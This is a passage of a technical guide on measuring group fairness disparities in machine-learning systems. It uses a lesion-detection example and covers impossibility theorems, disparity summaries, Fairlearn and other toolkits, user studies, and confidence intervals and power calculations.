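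A tool that flagged nobody would satisfy both criteria, so neither ensures that a system works well. **Bounded group loss** sets a maximum for the average loss in each group and does not require the groups to be equal. If the maximum is 0.30, the lesion tool passes in group A, where its average loss is 0.19, and fails in group B, where it is 0.55. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) connect the criterion with speech and face recognition, where the aim is good service for everyone. They also suggest using it as a diagnostic. If no model can meet the limit for some group, the developer needs more data, or more informative data, on that group.

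Fairlearn links demographic parity mainly to allocation harms and bounded group loss mainly to quality-of-service harms. It treats equalized odds and equal opportunity as possible signs of either kind of harm.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

It would be convenient to require equal sensitivity, equal false positive rates and equal precision all at once. When base rates differ, this is almost never possible. To see why, take a group of *n* people with base rate *p*. The number of true positives is sensitivity × *p* × *n*, and the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − *p*) × *n*, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that are true positives, so (1 − precision) ÷ precision is the number of false positives for each true positive:

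(1 − precision) ÷ precision = [FPR × (1 − *p*)] ÷ [sensitivity × *p*]

Rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to settle a public argument:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × sensitivity

It holds for both groups in the example:

group A: (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.10

group B: (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.25 ÷ 0.75) × 0.75 = 0.0625

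Now suppose a developer gives B the same precision and sensitivity as A, 50% and 90%. The identity then fixes B's false positive rate at 0.25 × 1 × 0.9 = 22.5%, against 10% in A. The developer could lower it to 10% only by letting precision or sensitivity differ again. Tuning the tool can't avoid this, because the first factor depends only on how common cancer is.

The one exception is a tool with no false alarms. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and its sensitivity could also be equal at, say, 80%. But a cleared person in B would still be more likely to have cancer than a cleared person in A, because cancer is more common in B. For that risk to be equal as well, the tool would have to catch every cancer, which means it would make no errors at all.

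Chouldechova addressed a dispute about COMPAS, software that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for either group. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision and equal sensitivity for the two groups would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

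Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, ill people have the same average score in both groups, and so do healthy people. All three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The reasoning is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of its members who are ill. Let *y* be the average score of ill people and *x* the average score of healthy people. Then:

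*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, so *x* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

For A this means *x* = (1 − *y*) ÷ 9, and for B it means *x* = (1 − *y*) ÷ 4. Both can be true only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, in which case every ill person scores 100% and every healthy person scores zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

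An auditor can't determine from these results which measure to give up. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a textbook chapter, argues that each criterion reflects a different view of what harms people, so the choice between them is a moral one. The choice is fairly easy for the lesion tool because a missed cancer is the worst outcome. Sensitivity should come first, and the clinic should expect precision to differ between groups. The choice is harder when both kinds of error do serious damage, as in a criminal court.

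Unequal error rates also don't prove that someone built the system badly. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will usually have different sensitivities and false positive rates in groups whose data differ. The gap is still worth reporting, because a missed cancer harms the patient just as much when no better predictor is possible.

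### Difference, ratio, gap to the overall value and worst group

Once the auditor has a figure for each group, there are several ways to summarise how they differ. The table applies four of them to sensitivity and to its complement, the miss rate:

| Summary | Sensitivity | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B | 90% and 75% | 10% and 25% |
| Everyone together | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Difference (highest minus lowest) | 15 points | 15 points |
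| Ratio (lowest ÷ highest) | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Largest gap to the overall value | 12.3 points | 12.3 points |
| Worst-group performance | 75% | 25% |

The two columns describe the same patients, but the ratio is 0.83 in one and 0.40 in the other. Anyone who wanted the disparity to look small could report the ratio of sensitivities. The same problem arises in public health. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* notes that the size of a relative inequality depends on whether one counts people with a disease or people without it, and advises analysts to be consistent. For systems that rarely fail, the ratio of failure rates is more informative. If a system succeeds for 99.9% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio of success rates is 0.99, although the system fails ten times as often for the second group. Some authors divide the highest value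 by the lowest, which turns 0.40 into 2.5, so a report needs to state which value is the denominator.

The difference and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. Suppose an update to the lesion tool reduces missed cancers from nine to three in A and from five to three in B. The miss rates are now 3.3% and 15%. The difference has fallen from 15 to 11.7 percentage points, but B's miss rate has risen from 2.5 to 4.5 times A's. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* describes the same effect in disease statistics and reports that reviews typically recommend giving both figures.

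Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues for ratios. Error rates of 51% and 50% differ by one point, as do rates of 2% and 1%, but in the second pair one group's rate is double the other's. Than acknowledges that ratios are unreliable when both rates are tiny, because a few errors can double one of them, and so sets a minimum for the denominator. With a minimum of 1%, rates of 0.03% and 0.01% give 0.03 ÷ 1 = 0.03 rather than 3. Differences have the advantage of translating directly into numbers of people. A 15-point gap in the rate of missed cancers means 15 more missed for every 100 patients who have cancer, while a ratio of 2.5 could mean far more or far fewer.

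The gap to the overall value is convenient when there are many groups, but the overall value mostly reflects the largest group, here A, which has 90 of the 110 people with cancer. If the two groups' sensitivities were swapped, overall sensitivity would be about 78%. A would then be the badly served group but would fall less than three points below the overall value, and the smaller group would have the larger gap even though the tool served it well.

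*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists other ways to summarize disparities across more than two groups, including the variance of the group values and their average distance from the mean. It also shows that such measures tend to exaggerate disparities when groups are small. Any single summary loses information, so none can replace a table of results for every group. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90% for four groups and 75% for a fifth. If it instead had a sensitivity of 90% for one group and 75% for the other four, the difference, ratio, variance, average distance from the mean and worst-group performance would all be the same, but the tool would serve four times as many groups badly.

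### Measuring the gap or the worst-off group's level

Difference and ratio measure inequality between groups, while worst-group performance and bounded group loss measure how well the worst-served group does, regardless of how well the other groups do. The two approaches can rank the same systems differently.

One reason to measure the gap is that it shows what may be achievable. A sensitivity of 75% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the task is, but if the tool reaches 90% for another group, it is reasonable to ask why it can't do so for both. A worst-group figure leaves out this comparison, since it would be 75% whether the other group's sensitivity was 76% or 99%. People may also object to getting worse service than others for the same price, even if theirs is adequate.

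The main argument against measuring only the gap is that a developer can close it by levelling down, making the system worse for the better-served group. If the tool caught 68 cancers in A instead of 81, the gap in sensitivity would shrink to less than one point, but the tool would miss 13 more cancers. Equality can also do a lot of harm when one group's cases really are harder. If no method could miss fewer than 20% of cancers in B, equal miss rates would mean missing at least 20% in A as well. Agarwal and colleagues prefer bounded group loss for this reason. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a compromise that combines equality with a minimum for each group, set so that the better-off group can't be made worse off.

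A system can raise its worst-group sensitivity by flagging everybody, but in medicine this would lead to unnecessary tests. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that such tests are alarming at best and can be fatal. A minimum sensitivity therefore needs to come with a maximum false positive rate. The worst-off group may also have the hardest cases, in which case its score reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the system.

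Another option is to measure each group's regret, which is the gap between its result and the best result any model could achieve for that group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares methods that minimise the largest regret with methods that minimise the worst group's error, and shows that they can select different models. Suppose the lowest possible miss rate were 5% in A and 20% in B. Both groups would then have a regret of five points, so the tool would show no disparity by this measure. But the lowest possible rate depends on what the developer is prepared to change. If B's photographs are harder only because the camera handles dark skin poorly, a better camera would lower the 20%, and regret measured against that figure would leave out the errors the camera causes.

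On balance, the level is the better basis for deciding whether to use a system, because it describes what happens to the people it serves worst. The gap is better as a warning that something may be fixable. Both come from the same group results, so there is little reason to report only one. Which measures to emphasise depends on the system:

| Situation | Performance measure | Disparity measure |
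|---|---|---|
| A missed case does most harm, as in cancer screening | Sensitivity, with the false positive rate beside it | Difference and worst-group performance |
| A false alarm does most harm, as in blocking payments | False positive rate | Difference, plus the ratio if rates are low |
| Staff must follow up every flag | Precision, with base rates beside it | Difference, though equality is unlikely if base rates differ |
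| People use the score as a probability | Calibration error | Worst-group performance |
| Nobody has chosen a threshold yet | AUC | Difference, then error rates once there is a threshold |
| The output is a number or a transcript | Average loss | Worst-group performance against a fixed limit |
| Failures are very rare | Failure rate, not success rate | Ratio with a floor, plus the difference |

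## Computing disparities with fairness toolkits

An auditor could calculate the lesion tool's results for two groups in a spreadsheet. Fairness toolkits are more useful when there are dozens of groups and several measures, or when a team repeats the test for every new version of a system. Given the same data, toolkits should agree on each group's sensitivity. They differ in how they combine the group results into one number, which readers can easily misread if they don't know the settings used.

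### The lesion tool in Fairlearn

Fairlearn's main tool for measurement is a Python class, MetricFrame. It needs the correct answers, the system's outputs, each person's group and one or more functions that compute a performance measure. This code rebuilds the lesion test set from its eight counts and passes it to MetricFrame:

```python
import pandas as pd
from fairlearn.metrics import MetricFrame, count, false_positive_rate
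from sklearn.metrics import accuracy_score, recall_score

# group, ill (1 = yes), flagged (1 = yes), number of people
cells = [("A", 1, 1, 81), ("A", 1, 0, 9), ("A", 0, 1, 81), ("A", 0, 0, 729),
         ("B", 1, 1, 15), ("B", 1, 0, 5), ("B", 0, 1, 5), ("B", 0, 0, 75)]
people = pd.DataFrame([c[:3] for c in cells for _ in range(c[3])],
                      columns=["group", "ill", "flagged"])

mf = MetricFrame(
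    metrics={"accuracy": accuracy_score, "sensitivity": recall_score,
             "fpr": false_positive_rate, "count": count},
    y_true=people["ill"], y_pred=people["flagged"],
    sensitive_features=people["group"])
```

`mf.overall` holds the results for all 1,000 people, including a sensitivity of 0.873. `mf.by_group` holds the disaggregated evaluation:

```
       accuracy  sensitivity     fpr  count
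group
A           0.9         0.90  0.1000  900.0
B           0.9         0.75  0.0625  100.0
```

Two methods, `difference()` and `ratio()`, summarise the gap. By default they compare the highest group with the lowest. With the setting `method="to_overall"` they compare each group with the whole test set and keep the largest gap:

| Call | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
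| `mf.difference()` | 0 | 0.150 | 0.038 |
| `mf.difference(method="to_overall")` | 0 | 0.123 | 0.034 |
| `mf.ratio()` | 1 | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| `mf.ratio(method="to_overall")` | 1 | 0.859 | 0.647 |

For rates like these, comparing groups with the overall value never gives a larger gap than comparing the highest and lowest groups with each other, because the overall value lies between those two.

Fairlearn makes every difference positive and every ratio at most one, so neither number shows which group is worse off. The auditor has to look at the group table or get the name of the lowest group with `mf.by_group["sensitivity"].idxmin()`, which returns B. The methods `group_min()` and `group_max()` return the smallest and largest group values, but neither accounts for whether a high value is good. The worst value is the minimum for sensitivity and usually the maximum for false positive rate.

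MetricFrame accepts any function whose first two inputs are the correct answers and the system's outputs, so an auditor could write one for the average loss used earlier. Fairlearn's worked example *MetricFrame* computes a full confusion matrix for each group and takes images as input. MetricFrame can also estimate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the test set.

### Small groups, crossed groups and control features

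Fairlearn recommends adding `count` to the measures to reveal groups so small that chance could explain their results. But the count can be misleading, because each rate depends on only some of the people in a group. In Fairlearn's example of 18 people in three groups, the false positive rate is 1.0 in group a and 0 in group b, the largest gap possible. The counts for these groups are four and six, but the false positive rates are based on only two true "no" cases in a and one in b. For the lesion tool, it would be better to list the number of ill people beside each sensitivity.

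If an auditor supplies two characteristics, such as group and age band, MetricFrame reports results for every combination. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* splits the same 18 people into six combinations. Sensitivity now ranges from 0 to 1, but each 0 or 1 comes from a single person.

An empty combination appears as NaN, meaning "not a number". A combination with healthy people but nobody ill is more misleading, because scikit-learn's sensitivity function, used in the code above, issues a warning and returns 0 by default. That looks like the worst possible service, although there were no ill people for the system to detect. The remedy is to set the function's `zero_division` option to NaN, using Python's `functools.partial`, before passing the function to MetricFrame.

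A control feature also splits the data, but the software then measures the gap separately within each part. Suppose the lesion test set also records which camera took each photograph:

| Camera | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 92.5% (74 of 80) | 90% (9 of 10) | 2.5 points |
| Phone | 70% (7 of 10) | 60% (6 of 10) | 10 points |

If the camera is a control feature, `difference()` returns the two figures in the last column. If the camera is a second sensitive feature, it returns 32.5 points, the gap between A with a specialist camera and B with a phone. Without the camera, it returns the original 15 points. The first two settings give the same percentages for each combination, so a reader who sees only the summary needs to know which setting the auditor chose.

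Fairlearn advises caution with control features. In its example, a lender compares approval rates within income bands, but past discrimination may have affected people's incomes. Likewise, if B's clinics have only phone cameras, patients in B get worse service even if the tool treats every phone photograph alike.

### Versions and recent changes

The latest version of Fairlearn listed on the package index piwheels (*fairlearn*) is 0.14.0, from June 2026. Recent releases have changed little about how MetricFrame measures disparities. Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* notes mostly concern compatibility with newer versions of Python and the scientific library SciPy, and its *v0.13.0* notes, from October 2025, mostly concern the repair algorithms. Fairlearn's *v0.12.0* notes, from December 2024, describe a fix that matters more to auditors. It corrected the resampling used for confidence intervals when some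 people's group was missing, so intervals from older versions need checking if the data had such gaps.

Code in tutorials from before mid-2021 may also fail, because version 0.7.0 began requiring users to name each argument to `MetricFrame` and renamed the `metric` argument to `metrics`.

### How other toolkits frame the comparison

**AI Fairness 360** (AIF360), which IBM developed, asks the user to name a privileged and an unprivileged group. It subtracts the privileged group's value from the unprivileged group's, or divides by it, so the result depends on which group is labeled privileged. With A as the privileged group, the difference in sensitivity is −0.15, and swapping the labels changes it to +0.15. "Privileged" describes a group's position in society, which may not match how well a particular system serves it.

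Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* that AIF360 has over 71 measures, and that IBM advises using it only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. The lesion tool fits that description, but dictation software doesn't.

AIF360 also requires the user to specify which answer is "favourable", and it computes sensitivity for that answer. Being healthy is good news, so a user might well choose "healthy" for the lesion tool. The "equal opportunity difference" would then compare the shares of healthy people whom the tool correctly clears, 93.75% in B and 90% in A. The result, +0.04, suggests that the tool serves B slightly better, but it leaves out the missed cancers.

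**Aequitas**, which began at the University of Chicago, divides each group's value on a measure by a reference group's value. The user can name the reference group or let the software pick the largest group or the one with the lowest value. Its "fairness tree" helps users choose a measure based on whether they are concerned about who gets selected or about errors, and whether a "yes" helps people or punishes them. For a tool that helps people get treatment, the tree leads to measures of missed cases. Ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 pass by default, so the lesion tool passes on sensitivity, at 0.83, and fails on miss rate, at 2.5.

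Google's **Fairness Indicators** plots measures for "slices" of the data, which can be defined by demographic group or any other recorded attribute, and can show several thresholds at once. It compares each slice with a baseline, normally the whole test set. Google's **What-If Tool** lets a user explore a model by hand, for example by editing one person's data to see how the score changes or by moving the threshold for each group.

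**OxonFair**, by Delaney and colleagues, can infer missing group labels. It lets users write their own measure as a formula in the four counts, and it handles images and text as well as tables. In the statistical language R, **fairmetrics** reports differences and ratios between groups with confidence intervals. An older R package, **fairness**, was updated in December 2025 for the first time since April 2021, according to R-universe, mainly to keep it working with a plotting library.

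The table shows how some of these toolkits would report the lesion tool's miss rates of 10% and 25%. The release dates are from a comparison in Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, as of June 2026. The comparison omits OxonFair and fairmetrics.

| Toolkit | What it compares a group with | Result for the lesion tool | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | The group at the other extreme | Difference 0.15, ratio 0.40 | June 2026 |
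| AIF360 | The privileged group | +0.15 if that is A, −0.15 if it is B | April 2024 |
| Aequitas | A reference group | 2.5 for B against A, 0.4 for A against B | February 2026 |
| Fairness Indicators | A baseline, normally everyone | A 21% below the baseline, B 96% above it | June 2026 |
| What-If Tool | Nothing, as the user compares by eye | 10% and 25% | October 2021 |

The What-If Tool looks abandoned, and AIF360 had gone more than two years without a release. Both may still run, but an auditor who needs to repeat a test for years would be safer with one of the others. Oracle's fairness module uses another convention, dividing each group's selection rate by the rate among everyone outside the group. This avoids the weakness of comparing a group with an overall rate that includes the group itself.

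### When two gaps cancel out

The numbers diverge further when a toolkit merges several gaps into one. By default, Fairlearn's equalized odds difference takes the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. AIF360's "average odds difference" takes the average of the signed gaps:

½ × [(FPR in B − FPR in A) + (sensitivity in B − sensitivity in A)]

Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for another library, has a measure with almost the same name, "average odds", but reverses the sign of the sensitivity gap:

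½ × [(FPR in B − FPR in A) + (sensitivity in A − sensitivity in B)]

The table applies all three to the lesion tool, and to an invented tool that is worse for B on both counts, with a sensitivity 15 points lower and a false positive rate 15 points higher:

| Measure | Lesion tool | Tool worse for B on both counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, larger gap | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| AIF360, average of signed gaps | −0.094 | 0 |
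| Fidelity, sensitivity gap reversed | 0.056 | 0.150 |

AIF360's measure is zero for the second tool, even though that tool misses more of B's cancers and gives B more false alarms. In a code discussion on GitHub, a Fairlearn contributor was "very surprised" that AIF360 would let the gaps cancel out. The formula makes more sense for loans, where even a mistaken "yes" benefits the applicant, so a higher false positive rate can offset a lower sensitivity. Fidelity's version counts both kinds of error as harmful. But it would be zero if B's sensitivity and false positive rate were both lower than A's by the same amount, which can happen when a tool needs stronger evidence to flag people in B. Reporting the two gaps separately is safer.

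### Libraries for language models

Fairlearn and AIF360 work from predictions that are right or wrong. Language models produce free text, and researchers have devised tests of both this text and the models' internal workings. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that combines these tests, with 33 measures, 14 methods for reducing bias, and 14 checks on the test data and on the software that scores the model's answers.

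Many measures of bias in language models have little to do with quality of service. Intrinsic measures examine a model's internal representations. One tests whether the model associates some groups of people more closely with certain words, which may reveal a stereotype but doesn't show whether the model answers one group's questions worse. Extrinsic measures assess the model's behavior. The extrinsic measures in FairLMs include the gap in equal opportunity, and an auditor of service quality should start there.

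FairLMs has two features that would also be useful in general toolkits. Before running a measure, it checks whether the model and data meet the measure's stated requirements. It also stores the settings, the library version and a fingerprint of the data with each result, so a reader can later see which defaults produced a number. Neither feature can show whether the measure suits the purpose.

### What happens when people use toolkits

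Deng and colleagues watched people in industry try Fairlearn and AIF360 for the first time. All of the participants had dealt with fairness problems at work. Their task was to build a model that predicted which Portuguese secondary-school students needed extra tutoring, from a dataset of about 650. Eleven people finished. The study is now several years old and both toolkits have changed, but the mistakes it found don't depend on the version:

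- Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such columns. None of the seven considered that other columns might reveal the same information.
- Seven had planned to predict a number. After seeing that the toolkits gave more support for yes-or-no predictions, five of them changed the problem to fit.
- Most copied code directly from the toolkits' examples.

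Predicting pass or fail instead of marks can hide a disparity. If a model's predicted marks are off by one point for one group and three points for another, but rarely fall on the wrong side of the pass mark, a comparison of pass or fail predictions will show almost no gap. Removing a column such as sex from the test data as well as the training data makes the audit impossible, because MetricFrame then has no groups to compare.

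The participants may have taken more shortcuts than usual because the interviews lasted only an hour. But they said they worked the same way in their jobs, and 14 of the 24 people who answered the relevant question in an accompanying survey said they would look for the fastest fix. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness.

Many teams may not use a toolkit. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people at a South American software company in mid-2024. The participants worked on four AI projects, including a sign-language translator and a face recognition system, and their testing was mostly improvised. They tried the system on people with different skin tones, edited images to change clothing or hand features, and computed accuracy, precision and recall. The specialised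 tools they described were generative models, which they used to create images of under-represented people or to look for patterns in data.

Participants also complained of a lack of fairness tools, although AIF360 and Aequitas had been free to download for about six years. Participants may not have known about these tools, or may have found that they didn't suit video and text. Another possible reason is that many such tools are hard to use. In *Bita*, Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) cite evaluations that found broken dependencies, thin documentation and an assumption that users are experts in machine learning. They were introducing a chatbot as an easier alternative, so they had an interest in stressing these problems. The participants were all interviewed at one company, so the interviews can't show how common their experiences are.

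A third study tested whether a simpler display would help people without technical training. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, worked with staff from a recruitment company to design a dashboard called FairAware. It shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to 10,000 invented job seekers, and hides the results for groups that are too small. The researchers recruited 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers online, and tested their understanding before and after they used the dashboard.

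Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice. Fourteen gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. The median score on the test of understanding was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, and a higher score didn't predict success at naming the group. Participants who spent longer on the tasks did better. How well participants thought they understood the tool correlated only weakly with their score (0.26) and more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51).

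These results suggest that people can find the lowest bar on a chart without knowing what it measures. That may be enough to notice a possible problem, but not to decide which measure matters or how large a gap is acceptable. But the low scores partly reflect this particular dashboard. Questions involving its "overall fairness score", a weighted mixture of four measures, made up 72% of the test, and only 16% of questions explicitly asked what the measures meant. Participants also spent an average of just 17 minutes on the tasks.

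FairAware's measures could also confuse an expert. One compares each group with the average, and another divides a group's rate by that of the most privileged group. A high ratio on the second measure means more equal treatment, but Verheyden and colleagues describe it in their discussion as a sign of unfairness.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics argue that toolkits reduce fairness to whatever is easy to compute, and let a team run a standard function, get an acceptable number and stop. Some evidence supports this. Fairlearn is, by its own account, best suited to allocation and quality-of-service harms because these are the easiest to measure. More direct evidence comes from the five participants who rewrote their problem to suit the software. One participant who objected to doing this said that the problem "should not be dependent on the functionality of the toolkits". No toolkit in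 the comparison table detects that the test set lacks people with a particular accent, or that the "correct" answers are wrong for one group.

Fairlearn's maintainers largely agree about the limits. Their FAQ states that the repair algorithms address only the kinds of unfairness that the supported measures can quantify, and that a team must also consider the social context and keep checking for harm after release. Fairlearn's user guide describes common fairness measures as "widely (if occasionally incautiously) used". *Group Fairness Metrics*, by one of Fairlearn's authors, warns that satisfying a measure does not imply that a system is legal. Microsoft's *Use Azure Machine Learning with the Fairlearn open-source package* says developers must also do a qualitative analysis.

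These warnings are sensible, but they are in documentation that hurried users skip. One of Deng and colleagues' participants went straight to Fairlearn's quick-start page, and two others looked for an example notebook to follow. Deng and colleagues therefore suggest putting warnings and checklists in the software, where users will see them while working. Verheyden and colleagues recommend short quizzes during use, because users' confidence doesn't reliably reflect their understanding. Neither group tested its suggestion.

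The objection applies most strongly to a single score with a pass mark. A table of results by group, with the number of relevant cases in each, is much harder to treat as a formality. The interviews at the South American company also suggest that teams without a toolkit don't necessarily audit more thoughtfully. They may compute one accuracy figure for everybody or test the system on whoever is available.

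## Telling a real gap from chance

The lesion tool caught 90% of the cancers in group A and 75% of those in group B. Both figures would be different with a new sample of patients, and group B's could change a lot because it comes from only 20 people. An auditor has to determine whether chance alone could have produced the gap, and whether the test was large enough to detect a gap that matters. The methods below assume that the group labels are correct, because accounting for chance does not remove the distortion caused by wrong labels.

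### How uncertain the lesion tool's gap is

A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured value, from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a share *p* of *n* people, the Wilson interval works well even when *n* is small:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For B, *p* is 0.75 and *n* is 20:

(0.75 + 0.096 ± 1.96 × √[0.0094 + 0.0024]) ÷ 1.192 = 0.53 to 0.89

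The same sum for A's 90 ill people gives 0.82 to 0.95. A simple interval for the gap starts from its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in it:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 90 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 20) = √(0.0010 + 0.0094) = 0.102

15 points ± 1.96 × 10.2 points = −5 to +35 points

The simple formula is rough for so few people. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a better interval for the gap, from about −1 to +37 points. Both this interval and the simple formula's contain zero, so the tool may serve the two groups equally well, but it may also miss cancers in B far more often than in A. About 90% of the uncertainty comes from B, so testing more people in A would hardly narrow the interval.

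These formulas assume that the cases are independent. If the test set held five photographs of each patient, the auditor would have to count patients rather than photographs. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from speech recognition, where a well-known dataset has 4,282 recorded snippets but only 105 speakers. Averaging the errors for each speaker first made the intervals much wider.

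An interval also shows how easily a verdict could change. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes fairness audits repeated with the same models under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark changed, compared with none of the other 43. Many of these verdicts shared the same records, so the counts are weaker evidence than they appear.

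### How many people a test needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size. Auditors commonly aim for 80%. To detect a gap between sensitivities of 90% and 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, the number of ill people needed in each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² = 97

So the auditor needs about 100 ill people in each group. In group B, where one person in five has cancer, this means testing 500 people instead of 100. If the true gap were 15 points, the simple interval from the present test set would exclude zero only about three times in ten. Smaller gaps need far larger samples, such as about 330 ill people in each group to detect the difference between 90% and 82.5%.

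A power calculation is most useful before anyone collects data. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, used one to raise the number of prompt pairs from 30 to 50 in its test of whether a model refuses one group's requests more often. By that calculation, 30 pairs could reveal only very large differences in refusals, and even 50 would detect only large ones.

### Why the largest gap is too large

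Suppose a system is 90% accurate for each of ten groups, and the auditor tests 50 people from each. By chance, some groups will score above 90% and some below. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50), or 4.2 points. The highest of ten such scores exceeds the lowest by about 3.1 standard errors on average, so the auditor should expect a gap of about 13 points even though the true gap is zero. With 100 groups of 50 people, the expected gap would be about 21 points.

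This makes it misleading to compare the largest gap across characteristics. A system tested on 40 languages and 15 age bands will probably show a larger gap by language even if neither affects its performance. This is the exaggeration that Lum and colleagues found in every summary they examined. For the variance of the group scores, they could calculate it exactly:

expected variance of the measured scores = variance of the true scores + average squared standard error

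Their correction subtracts the last term, the average squared standard error, from the variance of the measured scores and reports zero if the result is negative. In the ten-group example, the expected variance of the measured scores and the average squared standard error are both 0.0018, so the subtraction leaves zero on average. For the lesion tool, the correction lowers the variance of the two sensitivities from 0.0113 to 0.0061, equivalent to reducing the gap from 15 points to 11.

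The correction applies only to the variance, which is harder to explain to a manager than a gap in percentage points. With only a few groups, a simpler approach is to choose the two groups to compare before the test and report the signed difference between them. Because that difference can be positive or negative, chance does not bias it in one direction.

### The bootstrap

Some measures have no convenient formula for their uncertainty. The bootstrap estimates it by treating the test set as if it were the whole population and sampling from it repeatedly. For the lesion tool it works as follows:

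1. Draw 1,000 people at random from the 1,000 in the test set, returning each one before the next draw. Some people will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute each group's sensitivity, and the gap between them, in the new sample.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Put the 1,000 gaps in order and discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The remaining range is a 95% interval.

Fairlearn's MetricFrame does this when the user sets the number of resamples and the percentiles to report:

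```python
mf = MetricFrame(
    metrics={"sensitivity": recall_score},
    y_true=people["ill"], y_pred=people["flagged"],
    sensitive_features=people["group"],
    n_boot=1000, ci_quantiles=[0.025, 0.975], random_state=1)

mf.by_group_ci       # lower and upper limits for each group
mf.difference_ci()   # lower and upper limits for the gap
```

Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* suggests that around 100 resamples can be enough. But for a 95% interval, only two or three of the 100 estimates would lie beyond each limit, so 1,000 resamples is safer. More resamples can't correct for a test set that doesn't represent the people who will use the system.

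Small groups cause two further problems for resampling. If a group has eight ill people and the tool caught all of them, every resample has a sensitivity of 100% and the interval has no width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 68% to 100%. If a group has only three ill people in a test set of 1,000, about 5% of resamples contain none of them, and scikit-learn by default records a sensitivity of zero for those.

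Fairlearn also warns users not to conclude that two groups are equal because their intervals overlap. The auditor should look at the interval for the gap between the groups. Suppose a tool catches 180 of 200 cancers in one group and 165 of 200 in another. The Wilson intervals are 85% to 93% and 77% to 87%, which overlap. But the interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 14.2 points, so there is evidence of a real difference.

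Even that interval can mislead if the gap is the largest value minus the smallest. This difference can't be negative in a resample, so its interval can't extend below zero and will almost always exclude it. For the lesion tool, `difference_ci()` would give roughly 1 to 35 points, but this doesn't prove a disparity, because the interval for the signed gap, A minus B, includes zero.

With many groups the problem is worse, because resampling adds a second round of chance variation to the variation already in the test set. In the example of ten equal groups, the average gap in the resamples would be about 18 points. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal true performance and found that 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value, even after the correction described above. They therefore subtract approximately twice as much from each resample:

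2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* − *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*², averaged over the groups

With this double correction, the intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of simulations, depending on the scenario. The researchers also applied the correction to a model that predicts whether people in US census data earn more than $50,000. The ordinary intervals suggested that sensitivity differed by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero, so the differences could be due to chance.

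An auditor can also use a permutation test, shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one. A plain shuffle can fail if the groups differ in other ways, such as their base rates. In a simulation in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020), the plain shuffle flagged a classifier with equal miss rates across groups about 11% of the time. Dividing each gap by its standard error made the test more reliable, and the adjusted test also outperformed a basic bootstrap.

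### What a claim of "no disparity" needs

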